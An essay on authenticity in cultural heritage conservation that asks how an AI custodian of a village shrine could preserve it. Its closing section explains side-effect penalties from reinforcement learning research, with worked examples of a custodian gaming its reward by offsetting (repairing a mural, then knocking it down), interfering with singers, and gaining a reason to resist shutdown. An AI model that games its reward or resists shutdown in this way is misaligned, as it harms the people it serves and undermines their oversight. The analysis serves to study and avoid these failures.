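In November 1994, forty-five specialists met in Nara, Japan, to reconsider the test of authenticity. They presented *The Nara Document on Authenticity* (1994) as an extension of the Venice Charter, but it moves the focus far from building materials. The document starts from the idea that people conserve things because they value them, and that understanding those values requires credible sources of information. Whether a thing is judged authentic therefore depends on whether the available written, oral, pictorial or physical evidence truthfully supports what people claim about it.

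Paragraph 13 lists what that evidence may concern: a place's form, materials, use, the traditions and skills behind it, its location, and its spirit and feeling, along with "other internal and external factors". The list keeps the four physical qualities of 1977 in some form and adds use, tradition and feeling. It gives these as aspects the sources "may include", so a site does not have to do well on every one, and other factors can also count.

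Paragraph 11 rules out applying the list as a universal rule. It states that judgements about value and the credibility of sources may differ between cultures and "even within the same culture", so they cannot rest on fixed criteria and each place must be judged in its own cultural context. At Ise, that context includes the expectation of rebuilding, so new cypress is not evidence of a fake. New timber in the roof of a medieval English barn might be, if the owner told visitors the roof was original.

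In an appendix to the Nara Document on Authenticity, Herb Stovel, one of the document's two editors, warned against imposing "mechanistic formulae or standardized procedures" to define or determine authenticity. He wanted each culture to develop its own methods of analysis.

The World Heritage Committee took more than a decade to write this into its guidelines. Japan's delegates repeatedly put the Nara document on the agenda, and in 1998 the Committee's Japanese chairman, Koïchiro Matsuura, spoke of balancing a culture of stone with a culture of wood, which needs restoration to survive. Greece worried that an ambiguous word would damage conservation policy, and Australia wanted more rigour to discourage over-restoration. The Committee endorsed the document in 1999 and added a version of the longer list to its guidelines in 2005.

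Many nominations changed only slowly after that. *Towards an Integrative Understanding of 'authenticity' of cultural heritage* (Lawless and Silva, 2017) examines the nomination files for 31 Asian sites listed between 2005 and 2014. It focuses on Asia because experts there had done so much to widen the idea of authenticity. Only five files made full use of the wider list and explained how the non-physical qualities would be looked after. Eight relied on physical evidence alone, though three of those nominations had begun before the new guidelines. The ratings are the researchers' own judgments, based on English-language files, and a site may be well kept even if its file is poor. Still, the study suggests that a longer list does little by itself to change what people think is worth recording.

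### Does Nara leave any standard?

If judgements vary even within a culture and no criterion is fixed, a government could rebuild whatever it liked and call the result authentic by appealing to spirit and feeling. Cameron asks whether the new approach permits unrestricted reconstruction and leaves the question open.

Stovel began to answer this in his appendix. He asked for specialists from several disciplines, written records of what authenticity means at each site, checks that the stated values represent a culture and the diversity of its interests, and as much agreement as possible between experts and community. He also asked for assessments to be revised as values and circumstances change. This sets a standard for how to reach a judgement without determining the result, and a ministry that consulted nobody and kept no records would fail to meet it.

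Jukka Jokilehto, a historian of conservation, resisted the relativism on different grounds. Lawless and Silva cite him, with others, as arguing that if authenticity is entirely a cultural construction, nobody can explain what is exceptional about a building's design, setting, materials or workmanship. For example, people may disagree about why a vault matters, but agreeing that medieval masons built it doesn't make it true if the concrete dates from 1950.

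Mostar, in Bosnia and Herzegovina, became a test of both replies in 2005. Bosnian Croat forces shelled its old bridge until it collapsed in 1993, and an international team later rebuilt it. ICOMOS had considerable reservations about the town because much of the fabric was new, but found that the wider list gave "a rather more positive" result. It judged that the bridge rested on thorough research and had "a kind of truthfulness", and that restoring what the place meant to people mattered more than the new stone. The United Kingdom's delegate replied that the bridge and buildings were replicas from 2003–2004. St Lucia's delegate, who had gone through the files, objected that builders had put up the rest of the area without consulting historical records, whatever the merits of the bridge. An independent evaluation also found the surroundings much less successful than the bridge.

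The St Lucian objection relied on records to distinguish a careful reconstruction from a careless one a few streets away, which is good evidence that the Nara Document had not abolished standards. But the Committee listed the whole area solely for its associations, as a symbol of reconciliation, so the standard did not decide the outcome. Stovel's process also offers no way to decide when a community remains divided after everyone has spoken, and the Nara Document calls only for each side to accept the legitimacy of the other's values.

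### Could an AI custodian score authenticity?

The six headings in paragraph 13 would be easy to turn into a scoring system. A system could give a building a mark under each heading, multiply the marks by weights, and add them up. The custodian would then choose the treatment with the highest total.

Suppose that the village council is choosing between two treatments for the shrine's rotting posts. Injecting them with resin earns 9 out of 10 for original matter and 2 for technique. Replacing them earns 1 for matter and 9 for technique. If *w* is the share of the weight that goes to matter, and technique gets the rest, the totals are:

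- resin: 9*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + 7*w*
- replacement: 1*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 8*w*

The two treatments tie when *w* is about 0.47. With half the weight on matter, resin scores 5.5 against 5 for replacement, and the carpenters' custom ends. Replacement wins by 5.8 to 4.8 if the weight on matter drops to 40 per cent. Even if the marks were accurate to a decimal place, the result would depend on a weight that nobody in the village has thought about. This is the kind of formula Stovel warned against, and it would be worse if a ministry fixed one weight for every shrine, temple and barn in the country.

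Adding up marks also lets a high score on one criterion offset a failure on another, even when that failure should be decisive. If a forger secretly replaced the mural, the new one could earn full marks for form, technique, setting and use, and none for material. With equal weights it would score 80 per cent, well ahead of a genuine but battered fragment in a museum. Under Nara's approach, the false account of the painting's origin would undermine the whole judgement. A system should reject any treatment that involves deception about origins, however well it scores otherwise.

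Some values are incompatible. Somhegyi (2025), in *Philosophical Reflections on the Significance of Preservation*, describes carved masks that the Makonde people of East Africa traditionally burn after ceremonies to rid them of evil spirits. A museum that keeps a mask breaks the custom, and no compromise between keeping and burning it would satisfy anybody. Hales (2023), in *Value Pluralism in Restoration Aesthetics*, reaches a similar conclusion about restoration in general, that no restorer can maximise all three legitimate values: relic value, which includes age and originality; aesthetic value; and practical value, meaning whether people can still use the thing as designed.

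An AI system can still help by estimating how much of a shrine's original plaster survives, or comparing new joints with old ones, and reporting each figure separately to the people who debate how much it matters. It should also record which description of the shrine the figures are meant to support, because the World Heritage cases differed on that point.

### Are originals worth the trouble?

All of this assumes that it matters whether a thing is the original. If a copy looks the same and does the same job, caring about the old planks may be superstition.

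Mark Sagoff objected to the repair of Michelangelo's *Pietà*, but his view, as the International Lexicon of Aesthetics describes it, allows a restorer to clean the statue and reattach fallen pieces. Adding new material, on this view, is worse than leaving the damage. Wreen (1985) notes that the Vatican's museum director decided on a complete restoration immediately after the attack, before knowing exactly what needed replacing. Sagoff's position is useful at least as a caution against deciding so hastily.

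But Sagoff's view depends on a theory of what the statue is. In *Preserving the Restoration of the Pietà*, Stopford considers damage that the statue might have suffered but did not, and argues from such cases that Sagoff's notion of its identity is deeply flawed. Stopford offers another account, on which the restoration was justified. Sagoff's view is also hard to apply to other cases. It suits a statue by one famous artist, but Ise has no such maker whose work a carpenter could spoil, and at the invented shrine it would justify protecting the mural much more easily than the frame.

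Carolyn Korsmeyer, a philosopher of art, defends the value of originals by appealing to touch. Someone who touches an old tool touches what its maker touched, and so feels in contact with the maker. Korsmeyer calls this the transitivity of touch, and thinks a replica lacks it even when nobody can see a difference. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes her dispute with Roger Michel, whose institute reconstructed the ancient arch at Palmyra, in Syria. Michel held that the concern with physical originals is Western, and that in other cultures such an object serves more as a visual reminder. His claim is too simple, given how much people within the same country disagreed about Drifter, but it raises the question of whether the experience Korsmeyer describes is universal or only common.

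The Philosophers' Magazine puts the sceptic's charge more bluntly, as the suspicion that allegiance to originals is a fetish or a kind of magical thinking. The suspicion has some merit, because if value passed by touch, the crate that carried a Vermeer would share the painting's value. *The Vanity of Small Differences* replies that even a response rooted in magical thinking is not plainly irrational when people judge art. That seems right, because a feeling of contact can draw attention to a fact about the object's past. But the feeling cannot establish that fact, because a good fake will produce the same feeling.

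A less mysterious defence appeals only to an object's history and requires no belief in magic. Matthes (2016), in *The ethics of historic preservation*, quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen on an eraser he had kept throughout his career. Cohen would have hated to lose it even if he were offered another with the same worn shape and dingy colour, because he wanted that particular eraser, with its history. Many villagers can share this kind of attachment to a mural their great-grandparents stood in front of.

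Matthes is careful about how much this proves. An owner who learned that a treasured Vermeer was a fake would feel differently about it, but that doesn't show the change is justified. He asks whether giving weight to the past merely indulges a psychological bias. A history also doesn't determine what people should do with it, since stories about a place are selective and the dominant one can obscure the others. In a later book, which Somhegyi reviews, Matthes puts less weight on stopping change and more on whether people have a part in managing it. By that standard, the carpenters' new posts are harmless, but a custodian that replaced the same posts overnight without telling anyone would do wrong, even with identical timber.

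The legal scholar Adler (2023) is more sceptical, arguing that authenticity in the art market is often arbitrary and "ultimately a mutually agreed upon fiction". That is plausible for a market that has to create scarcity among things anyone can copy. But it doesn't make an object's history a fiction, since dealers can influence what a signature is worth without changing who painted the picture.

### Perfect copies

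The psychologists George Newman and Paul Bloom ran five experiments to find out why people prefer originals, reported in *Art and authenticity* (2012). Participants read about an original and a duplicate, and the researchers varied the kind of object, such as a painting or a piece of furniture, and how the duplicate came about. In one set-up, described in Newman (2019), some participants read that an artist had painted a landscape and that a second artist saw it and decided to paint a very similar one. The results suggested that people value an artwork partly as a performance, so that copying is a lesser achievement than inventing, and partly because the artist physically handled it.

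The kind of object also matters. Newman later ran two experiments with Daniel Bartels and Rosanna Smith, according to The New York Times' *Giving Meaning to ‘Art’*. They asked whether people think of artworks more as they think of humans or of ordinary tools. Yale Daily News reports that the answer was somewhere in between, and that people believe a re-created artwork, like a re-created person, would lack something of the original's essence. Pacific Standard's *Why Original Artworks Move Us More Than Reproductions* adds that this does not apply to mundane objects such as tools. A village could therefore, without contradiction, want its old mural and not care about its old posts.

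Young children also often prefer an original to an identical copy. Bruce Hood and Bloom showed children aged three to six a "copying machine", a conjurer's trick that seemed to duplicate any object. According to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*, a quarter of the children refused to let the machine copy their favourite object, and most of those who agreed wanted the original back. The researchers also told six-year-olds that a metal goblet was special, either because it had belonged to the Queen or because it was made of precious metal. *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* reports that children often valued the Queen's possession above an identical copy, but not an object that was special for another reason. The children had little experience of art markets, so dealers and museums cannot be the whole explanation. However, they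 did know who the Queen was, and the attachments of children in one country are weak evidence of how people elsewhere regard shrines.

These experiments measure only how people think about originals, so they cannot show that the preference is correct. But they do matter for training an AI custodian. The objects in each experiment looked the same, so people's preferences followed what they believed about each object's past. If the custodian secretly replaced the mural with a perfect copy, the villagers would rate it as highly as before, and training a system on their ratings would not reward it for keeping the original.

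## How can a living tradition be preserved when it is meant to change?

The shrine's song has no fixed original. Every generation has changed it, so the present singers might not even like a recording of the first performance if somebody found one. Questions about the mural, such as how much old paint is left, have no clear equivalent for the song. But the village could still lose the song, and anyone who wants to prevent that needs to know what would count as losing it.

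The most widely accepted answer comes from the Convention for the Safeguarding of the Intangible Cultural Heritage, a treaty that UNESCO's General Conference adopted in 2003. It covers the practices, skills, knowledge and expressions that communities recognise as part of their heritage, along with the associated objects and places. Under the definition printed in UNESCO's *Basic Texts of the 2003 Convention* (2018), this heritage is passed from one generation to the next and "constantly recreated" by communities as their surroundings and history change. Changing the song is therefore part of preserving it, like replacing the shrine's posts.

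The treaty uses "safeguarding" to mean taking measures to keep such heritage viable. These measures include documentation and research, but also teaching, promotion and revival. A village that had a complete archive of a song but nobody able to sing it would not have safeguarded the song.

UNESCO first tried to preserve traditions by archiving them. Smeets (2025) recalls in *Definitions and Glossaries for UNESCO's 2003 Convention* that in a 1989 recommendation on folklore, "safeguarding" mainly meant documenting and archiving, and protecting researchers' interests. Participants at a 1999 conference in Washington criticised this approach, and experts who met in Turin two years later moved the definition towards the processes by which people learn and create. An engineer who thinks a good archive is enough to preserve a song would be returning to a policy UNESCO gave up.

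The treaty's negotiators left some important words undefined, including "communities", partly because they did not want to fix its interpretation for good. This was consistent with treating heritage as something that changes, but it has caused difficulties. In 2021 the body that evaluates nominations reported that it had sometimes had to ask whether government authorities could count as part of the community concerned. The Convention's treatment of languages is also awkward. In practice it covers them only indirectly, as vehicles for other heritage, and Smeets suggests that pressure from states unhappy with their own linguistic diversity may explain this. The shrine's song would therefore qualify without its language, although the song could hardly outlast the language in anything like its present form.

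### Setting authenticity aside

Specialists met again in Nara in October 2004 to mark the tenth anniversary of the Nara Document and the fortieth of the Venice Charter, according to Australia ICOMOS's *Yamato Declaration on Integrated Approaches for Safeguarding Tangible and Intangible Cultural Heritage*. In paragraph 8 of their declaration, which Smeets quotes, they reasoned that because people constantly recreate intangible heritage, "the term 'authenticity' as applied to tangible cultural heritage is not relevant" to identifying or safeguarding it. In 2015 the Convention's governing committee went further by adopting twelve ethical principles. Under the eighth, authenticity and exclusivity should not be concerns or obstacles in safeguarding. The principles are aspirational rather than binding, but evaluators object when a nomination form describes a practice as "authentic" or "unique".

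The reasoning works well for the song. To call one performance authentic, someone has to pick a date, and there is no better reason to pick one date than another. A custodian that scored each year's singing by its similarity to an early recording would mark down the changes that have kept the song in use.

But if a tourist board commissioned a tune last year and sold it as ancient, the villagers could fairly complain that it had lied. The Yamato wording leaves room for that complaint, since the specialists set aside only the idea of authenticity that people apply to objects. *Heritage and Societies*, a report on a 2012 conference, records the heritage consultant Harriet Deacon as saying that the intangible heritage committee does not welcome authenticity as experts define it, because the committee thinks communities should define it. This seems right about what belongs to a tradition, but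 a community's agreement can't change the history of a song or a building.

### When the record becomes the rule

Recording a song can fix it in one version without anybody intending to. A collector records one singer on one evening, and an archivist gives the recording a title. Teachers use it because it is the version they can get, and festival judges use it because they need a standard. The judges then mark down a woman whose grandmother taught her a different third verse, and after losing twice she may learn the archived version.

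Official lists carry the same risk. Under the Convention, states draw up inventories of the heritage on their territory and propose items for international lists. Wulf, in *Handbook on Intangible Cultural Practices as Global Strategies for the Future*, counts almost 700 practices in 180 countries on these lists. Each practice has to be described before it can be listed, and it is hard to describe a song without favouring one version. UNESCO tries to address this by requiring states to update their inventories regularly, and by encouraging museums and archives to present such heritage as constantly evolving and to concentrate on skills rather than objects. But an update comes too late if performers have already adjusted to the first description.

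A 1962 South Korean law allowed the state to designate traditional arts as important cultural properties and to name individual masters as their holders, who received a stipend and had to teach successors. The guiding principle was to keep each art's *wonhyeong*, or original form, which in practice often meant the form researchers had written down around the time of designation. Players of masked dance dramas had once improvised, but critics complained that the designated troupes kept to transcribed scripts, with jokes in archaic language that audiences no longer understood. A law that took effect in 2016 replaced "original form" with *jeonhyeong*, roughly "typical form", which lets an art change as long as its essential qualities remain.

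There is a good case for the older Korean system, because war and rapid industrialisation had left many of these arts with few performers, and the stipends gave masters a reason to keep teaching. Preserving a dance in a fixed form may well be better than losing it, particularly if the rules can be loosened later. But the state could have paid the masters to teach without also asking them to keep their art unchanged.

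An AI custodian could repeat the mistake much faster. It would probably choose the clearest recording, transcribe it, correct what sounded like slips, and use the result to answer every child who asked how the song goes. Measuring its success would also be difficult. UNESCO's framework for judging the Convention's results has 26 core indicators, but most concern institutions, courses, policies, inventories and public awareness, and none is simply a count of the people who can still practise a tradition.

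### A record that brought a language back

People have also used records to revive traditions that nobody was practising any longer. The Wampanoag people of southeastern Massachusetts had no fluent speakers of their language for more than a century. But they had a great deal of writing in it, including a Bible that the missionary John Eliot published in 1663 with the help of Native translators, and deeds and letters that Wampanoag people had written themselves. In 1993 Jessie Little Doe Baird, a Wampanoag woman, began working to bring the language back. She studied linguistics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and used related languages to work out pronunciations and words missing from the documents. Her daughter grew up as the first native speaker in generations.

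Eliot wanted to convert the Wampanoag and would not have expected his Bible to help revive their language. His case is a strong argument for recording things even when nobody knows how the record will be used. It also shows that a break in transmission need not be final. The revived language is partly a reconstruction, and nobody can check it against a seventeenth-century speaker, but children can grow up speaking it and teachers can make new words from old roots.

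The Wampanoag language had no living speakers for the documents to discourage, and the people reviving it were free to add to what they found. In Korea there were living performers, and officials expected them to match the record. A custodian should therefore probably record the shrine's song early and often, including several singers and all their disagreements, and keep the recordings away from anyone who would use them to say a singer is wrong.

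### Telling a change from a loss

If the singers may change the song, the custodian needs a way to tell when a change is a loss. It could ask whether the singers still recognise the song as theirs, whether people are still learning it, or whether the singers still have the power to change it.

Recognition is the test closest to the Convention's definition and the easiest to carry out. The custodian could play this year's performance to the older singers and ask if it is the same song. They would probably say yes, even if they disliked the tempo. But people compare a song with the version they grew up with, so it could shrink from forty verses to four over a century without any generation noticing a break. A custodian could also get people to recognize a particular version by playing one recording of it at every harvest for twenty years.

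Counting learners gives an earlier warning than the recognition test, which a song can pass even when it is in serious trouble because its ten remaining singers are all over seventy. But a school could pass a simple count by drilling every child in one fixed version, so the count should depend on what the learners can do. To carry the song on, a learner must be able to do more than repeat sounds memorised from a recording. For example, they might add a verse for a neighbour who died this year, in the right language and in a way that the other singers accept.

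The third test is who decides which verses to drop. UNESCO's 2015 principles support this test, since under them communities should have the primary role in safeguarding their heritage, judge its value themselves, and play a significant part in deciding what threatens it. But the test accepts any loss the singers choose, and their control means little if nobody sings well enough to use it.

The tests give different results for several things that might happen to the song:

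| What happens | Do the singers recognise it? | Do learners acquire it? | Can the singers still change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young singers drop three verses and add new names | Yes, with some grumbling | Yes | Yes |
| The school teaches one old recording word for word | Yes | Only as a fixed text | No, if the school corrects them |
| The custodian writes new verses each year and plays them over loudspeakers | Perhaps | No | No |
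| The singers switch to the national language | Some do | Yes | Yes |
| The last singers decide to stop | Yes, while they live | No | Yes, until they die |

The switch to the national language is the hardest of these. The song goes on and its singers chose the change, but the village has lost one of the few occasions on which people used the old language together. Whether the singers chose freely also matters. They might have switched because they enjoy the new words, or because their children came home from school ashamed of the old ones, and none of the tests would detect the difference unless somebody asked the singers why they switched.

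It is more useful to give each test a separate job than to choose between them. The custodian should raise the alarm when the number of capable learners falls. The singers' control should limit what the custodian may do in response, so it could offer to pay a teacher but could not decide on a definitive text. Recognition is then a reasonable way to check whether the help has changed the song into something else.

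### Lacquer patterns from a machine

Artisans have already faced a small version of this problem. *LacAIDes* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI tool that helps people decorate Chinese lacquerware with patterns that double as electronic circuits, so that a plate can respond to pressure, for example. The researchers adapted an image model to the craft using 946 traditional patterns vetted by three experienced artisans. Another part of the system checks finished designs and comments on features such as line width, connections and "cultural expression".

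Thirty-four people joined a month-long workshop that included making lacquerware by the traditional process. Fourteen finished, including three artisans, and all fourteen thought generative AI could help enliven such heritage. One artisan liked being able to preview a pattern before applying it in lacquer, and wanted ancient patterns stored for future makers to build on.

The artisans also had doubts. One wondered whether AI would replace craftspeople, because designing the pattern matters a lot in the traditional process and takes much of their effort. Another knew that the researchers had adapted the model using many real patterns, but still found a gap between some of its output and the real culture. An unidentified participant thought that people find more flexible solutions, whereas the AI's patterns are sometimes "in a fixed style".

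Three artisans are too few to represent a craft, and the people who stayed for the whole month were probably the more enthusiastic ones. The paper also gives the ages of all fourteen participants as 18 to 22, which is hard to reconcile with the artisans' average of ten years' experience. The doubts are perhaps more informative than the praise, since they came from people who mostly liked the tool.

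These details also bear on all three tests. Artisans recognised the 946 patterns as good examples, but that does not mean they would approve of what the model makes from them. The students learned to make lacquerware by hand, yet one of them valued the tool because it required little prior knowledge, and a maker who never has to learn how patterns work may never be able to change them. Control is also limited because the 946 patterns are fixed until somebody retrains the model. If a workshop invented a good new motif next year, the model would not have been trained on it, and the system might produce criticism of its cultural expression. Li and colleagues recommend that toolmakers design such systems together with craft communities. That would help most if the artisans could also add patterns, withdraw them, and overrule the comments.

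### When keeping a thing is the harm

Some things lose their purpose when people preserve them. Each winter, members of two clans of the Zuni, a Pueblo people of New Mexico, carve wooden figures of the twin war gods, the Ahayu:da. Religious leaders place them at open-air shrines to protect the Zuni and the wider world, and leave them exposed to the weather. When a new figure arrives, the old one is moved to a pile of earlier ones, where it still serves its purpose as it rots.

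From the late nineteenth century, collectors and anthropologists took many of these figures, and museums kept them dry, clean and safe from insects. By the ordinary standards of conservation, this was good care. Zuni leaders began asking for the figures back in 1978. They argued that the figures belonged to the whole community, so nobody had ever had the right to sell one or give it away. Some curators were reluctant to return objects that would decay, but by the early 1990s the Zuni had recovered more than sixty. They put them in a shrine with strong walls to keep out thieves and no roof, so that rain could fall on the figures.

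A custodian that measured its success by how much old wood still exists would count every one of these returns as a loss. Making a perfect scan first might not satisfy everyone either. Zuni leaders have also objected to some replicas, because making one uses knowledge that they think outsiders should not have.

People sometimes want to keep knowledge from spreading. In 1976 a group of Pitjantjatjara men from central Australia went to court over a book by the anthropologist Charles Mountford. Decades earlier, elders had told him in confidence about places and ceremonies that only initiated men were supposed to know, and the book included what they said. The men argued that their society would suffer if women, children and uninitiated men read the book, and the judge stopped its sale in the Northern Territory.

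UNESCO supports such restrictions, and its 2015 principles ask people to respect customary rules about access "even where these may limit broader public access". But the Convention also asks states to set up archives and make them easier to use, so its aims can conflict. The anthropologist Michael Brown raises a deeper objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Cultural Heritage* (2018) summarises as the question of whether people may restrict the flow of knowledge, even to protect vulnerable Indigenous communities from exploitation, if knowledge is meant to be free to all. One reply is that Indigenous groups more often want a say in how others use their heritage than complete control over it. That is probably true in general, though the Pitjantjatjara men did want to keep outsiders from reading the book. Their better argument was that Mountford had learned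 these things only because he seemed likely to keep them to himself.

Suppose the shrine's carpenters sing one verse only among themselves, when they lift the main beam. A custodian whose microphones are always on would record it by default. Recording everything first and deciding later is cautious for the mural, but here the recording itself would do the harm. Deleting the file might not undo that harm if the custodian had also trained on the verse. The carpenters may want the verse to die with them rather than be stored, and that is their decision, even though an archivist might find it painful.

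### Does anyone have a duty to keep a culture going?

The 2015 principles recognise a community's right to continue its practices, which is different from a duty to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2015 paper by the philosopher Chike Jeffers for the view that members of a cultural group may have a political obligation to take part in its practices so that the culture survives. The argument arises from cases where outsiders misrepresent a marginalised culture or crowd out the people who could speak for it, until its practices erode and its members are absorbed into the majority.

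An obligation of this kind has some appeal. If twenty young people each leave the singing to the other nineteen, the song will end even though all twenty wanted it to continue. And if a government spent decades punishing children for speaking the language, singing in it is partly a way of refusing to let that policy succeed. But the burden falls most heavily on members of the smallest groups. A young woman from a large nation can ignore its folk songs without guilt, while one from the shrine's village would have to give up her evenings because of a wrong others did. If she has an obligation, it seems her other plans can often outweigh it.

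Another objection is that talk of preserving a culture assumes it has a fixed essence. Critics such as the philosopher Seyla Benhabib accuse preservationists of treating cultures as static wholes with clear edges, which they have never been. This mistake can also hurt people, because once someone has written down what a real member sings, speaks and believes, a member's granddaughter who grew up in the city and knows half the words may no longer be accepted as a member herself.

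The political philosopher Alan Patten presents this as a dilemma. If claims about protecting a culture assume that it has an essence, they rest on a falsehood and can be oppressive. If they don't assume this, it is unclear what there is to protect, or why replacing the shrine's song with a pop song would be a loss rather than one more change.

One answer is to think of a culture as a chain. Today's singers need not share any verse with the singers of 1800, as long as each generation learned from the one before and kept enough of what it learned. On this view, some change may even be necessary for a culture to survive. A pop song that arrived over the radio would not be the same song, even if the villagers liked it better, because they did not learn it from the generation before. But the view does not specify how much each generation has to keep, and a chain can branch, leaving two villages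 with equally good claims to the song. Patten's own answer also relies on transmission. He identifies a culture by the shared conditions that form its members, rather than by beliefs or customs that they all hold.

These replies do not remove the danger of essentialism, but they make it a poor reason to do nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can also do harm by dismissing a group's claims as "essentializing". A villager who says "this is our song" may only be asking the school to stop correcting a verse, and is usually not proposing a theory of culture.

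Even if Jeffers is right, the obligation he describes belongs to members of the group, and an AI custodian is not one of them. The custodian could help members meet it by paying an elder to teach or buying a young singer's train ticket home for the harvest. It should not make her feel guilty if she stays in the city, or sing her part in her absence.

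## What goes wrong when "keep things as they are" becomes an AI system's objective?

A cautious engineer might try to avoid the arguments about the shrine. The council wants a few jobs done, such as drying out the wall, and presumably wants the custodian to leave everything else alone. The engineer could reward the custodian for finishing those jobs and penalize it for any other change. This requires no theory of restoration or authenticity, and it looks like the safest reading of "preserve".

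AI researchers studied this idea closely in the late 2010s, for reasons unrelated to heritage. They were worried about side effects, which are changes an AI system causes that its task does not require. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot that has to carry a box across a room. Its designer will reward it for delivering the box but may forget the vase in its path, and nobody can list everything the robot should not break. A general penalty for change would protect the vase even if the designer never thought of it.

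### A penalty for unwanted change

These researchers mostly used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many courses of action and learns which ones earn the most reward. At every step, the system receives

total reward = task reward − β × deviation from the baseline

The baseline is the state of the world that the designer uses for comparison, and the deviation measures how far the present world differs from it. The weight β (beta) sets how much the deviation matters.

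Designers set the penalty's weight so that the system will do necessary damage but avoid careless damage. A robot has to break eggs to make an omelette, so the reward for the omelette should outweigh the penalty for the eggs. Walking round a vase takes only a little longer, so the penalty for breaking it should outweigh the gain from a short cut. With a good weight, the shrine's custodian would drill through a plain part of the wall to fit a drainpipe, but not through the painting just to use less pipe.

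Designers often look for a good weight by starting with a high one and lowering it until the system does something useful. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, warn that the useful range can be so narrow that a single reduction takes the system from doing nothing to doing harm. Engineers can test for this safely in a simulation, but not on the village's only wall.

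The designer also has to decide how to measure deviation. An older measure depended only on whether the system could still return to the baseline. Once a robot has broken one vase, it can never return, so breaking another ninety-nine adds no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues proposed a finer measure, relative reachability, which averages, over all possible states of the world, how much harder each has become to reach than it would be from the baseline. Each further vase then adds to the penalty. But this average gives equal weight to a future in which the procession is intact and one in which somebody has painted it green, unless people tell the system which futures they care about.

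The penalty also doesn't distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones. If the custodian hires an apprentice, and the apprentice's family moves back to the village and starts singing, that counts as a deviation too. Lindner and colleagues conclude that designers still need some way to specify which effects are good, which the engineer had hoped to avoid doing.

### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the system is switched on. To test it, Krakovna and colleagues simulated a sushi restaurant on a small grid. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns its reward by reaching a goal square, and can get there just as fast without touching the sushi. When it was penalised for deviating from the starting state, using either of the finer measures of deviation, the agent took the dish off the belt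 because the sushi could not be restored once eaten. The researchers call this interference. An agent with no penalty left the sushi alone most of the time, so the penalty had made things worse.

An inaction baseline avoids this by comparing the present world with the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi in that world too, so the agent isn't penalized when it happens. A second grid shows the drawback. Here the belt carries a vase that will smash at the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an unbroken vase counts as a deviation. In five of the eight versions of the penalty tested, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected the reward, and then put the vase back so that it broke, a behavior called offsetting.

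The stepwise inaction baseline compares the world only with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at its latest step. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing keeps it safe, so the baseline gives the agent no incentive to put it back. This baseline avoided both interference and offsetting in the tests.

Each baseline resembles an approach to conservation, though none of the researchers were writing about heritage. The starting-state baseline is like keeping a building as the conservator found it. The inaction baseline is like letting decay continue and treating any rescue as interference. The stepwise baseline is closest to minimal intervention, since each treatment is compared with leaving the object alone at that point. The comparison is imperfect because conservators would make exceptions. Even the strongest advocates of managed decay would not repair a wall and then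 knock it down because it would have collapsed without them.

### Ten steps at the shrine

To see how these incentives would affect the shrine, suppose the custodian runs for ten steps, perhaps a year each, with a weight of 0.5. For simplicity, the deviation is 1 at any step when the thing being measured differs from its baseline and 0 otherwise.

After step 3, the singers drop a verse and add a new one. With a starting-state baseline, the custodian then loses 0.5 at each of the seven remaining steps, 3.5 in total, although it has done nothing. It can avoid the loss by stopping the singers from changing the song, for instance by paying the school to teach only the old words. Any method that prevents the whole loss and lowers its score by less than 3.5 leaves it better off.

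Suppose that the mural will fall off the wall after step 3 unless somebody acts, and that the custodian earns 5 for repairing it just in time. The inaction baseline is then a world in which the mural is on the floor, so after a successful repair the custodian loses 0.5 at each of the seven remaining steps and ends with 1.5. If it instead knocks the mural down one step after repairing it, it loses only 0.5 and keeps 4.5.

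The table gives the totals for each baseline, with the song and the mural as separate cases. The totals are based on the assumptions that the act of stopping the singers adds nothing to them and that the custodian has to stop the singers only once.

| What the custodian does | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets the singers change the song | −3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Stops the singers | 0 | −3.5 | −0.5 |
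| Lets the mural fall | −3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Repairs the mural and leaves it up | 5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Repairs the mural, then knocks it down a step later | 2 | 4.5 | 4 |

The starting-state baseline works well for the mural but badly for the song, and the reverse is true of the inaction baseline. An engineer who chose either for the whole shrine would damage something the village cares about.

Adjusting the weight β doesn't remove the reason to knock the mural down. With an inaction baseline, leaving the repaired mural up scores 5 − 7β and knocking it down scores 5 − β, so knocking it down scores higher whenever β is above zero. A smaller weight only narrows the difference. If β rises above 5/7, or about 0.71, repairing the mural and leaving it up even scores worse than letting it fall.

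A better remedy is to reward the result rather than the act. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, suggest rewarding every state in which the task is complete. If the custodian receives 5/7 for each of the seven steps that the mural is standing, its total reward is still 5, but it now gains about 0.21 a step by leaving the mural up. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the system ignore other damage. The reward also gives the system a reason to resist being switched off, because shutdown would end the reward. A custodian rewarded for a standing mural would have a similar reason to keep the carpenters away.

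The table, in which the stepwise column looks best, leaves out delayed effects. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. A stepwise penalty can include the predicted breakage when the agent opens the door. After that, the broken vase is part of what will happen by default, so the agent gains nothing by shutting the door. A custodian that had opened the shrine to film the mural would likewise have no reason to close it before the rain. The researchers therefore recommended returning to a baseline that runs from the start, together with a task reward that makes offsetting not worthwhile.

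The same 2020 paper gives a formal test for interference. The test sets the task reward to zero, so that only the penalty or bonus remains, and checks whether anything scores better than the default course of action. In the song example, with the starting state as the baseline, leaving the singers alone scores −3.5 and stopping them scores 0, so the custodian has an incentive to interfere.

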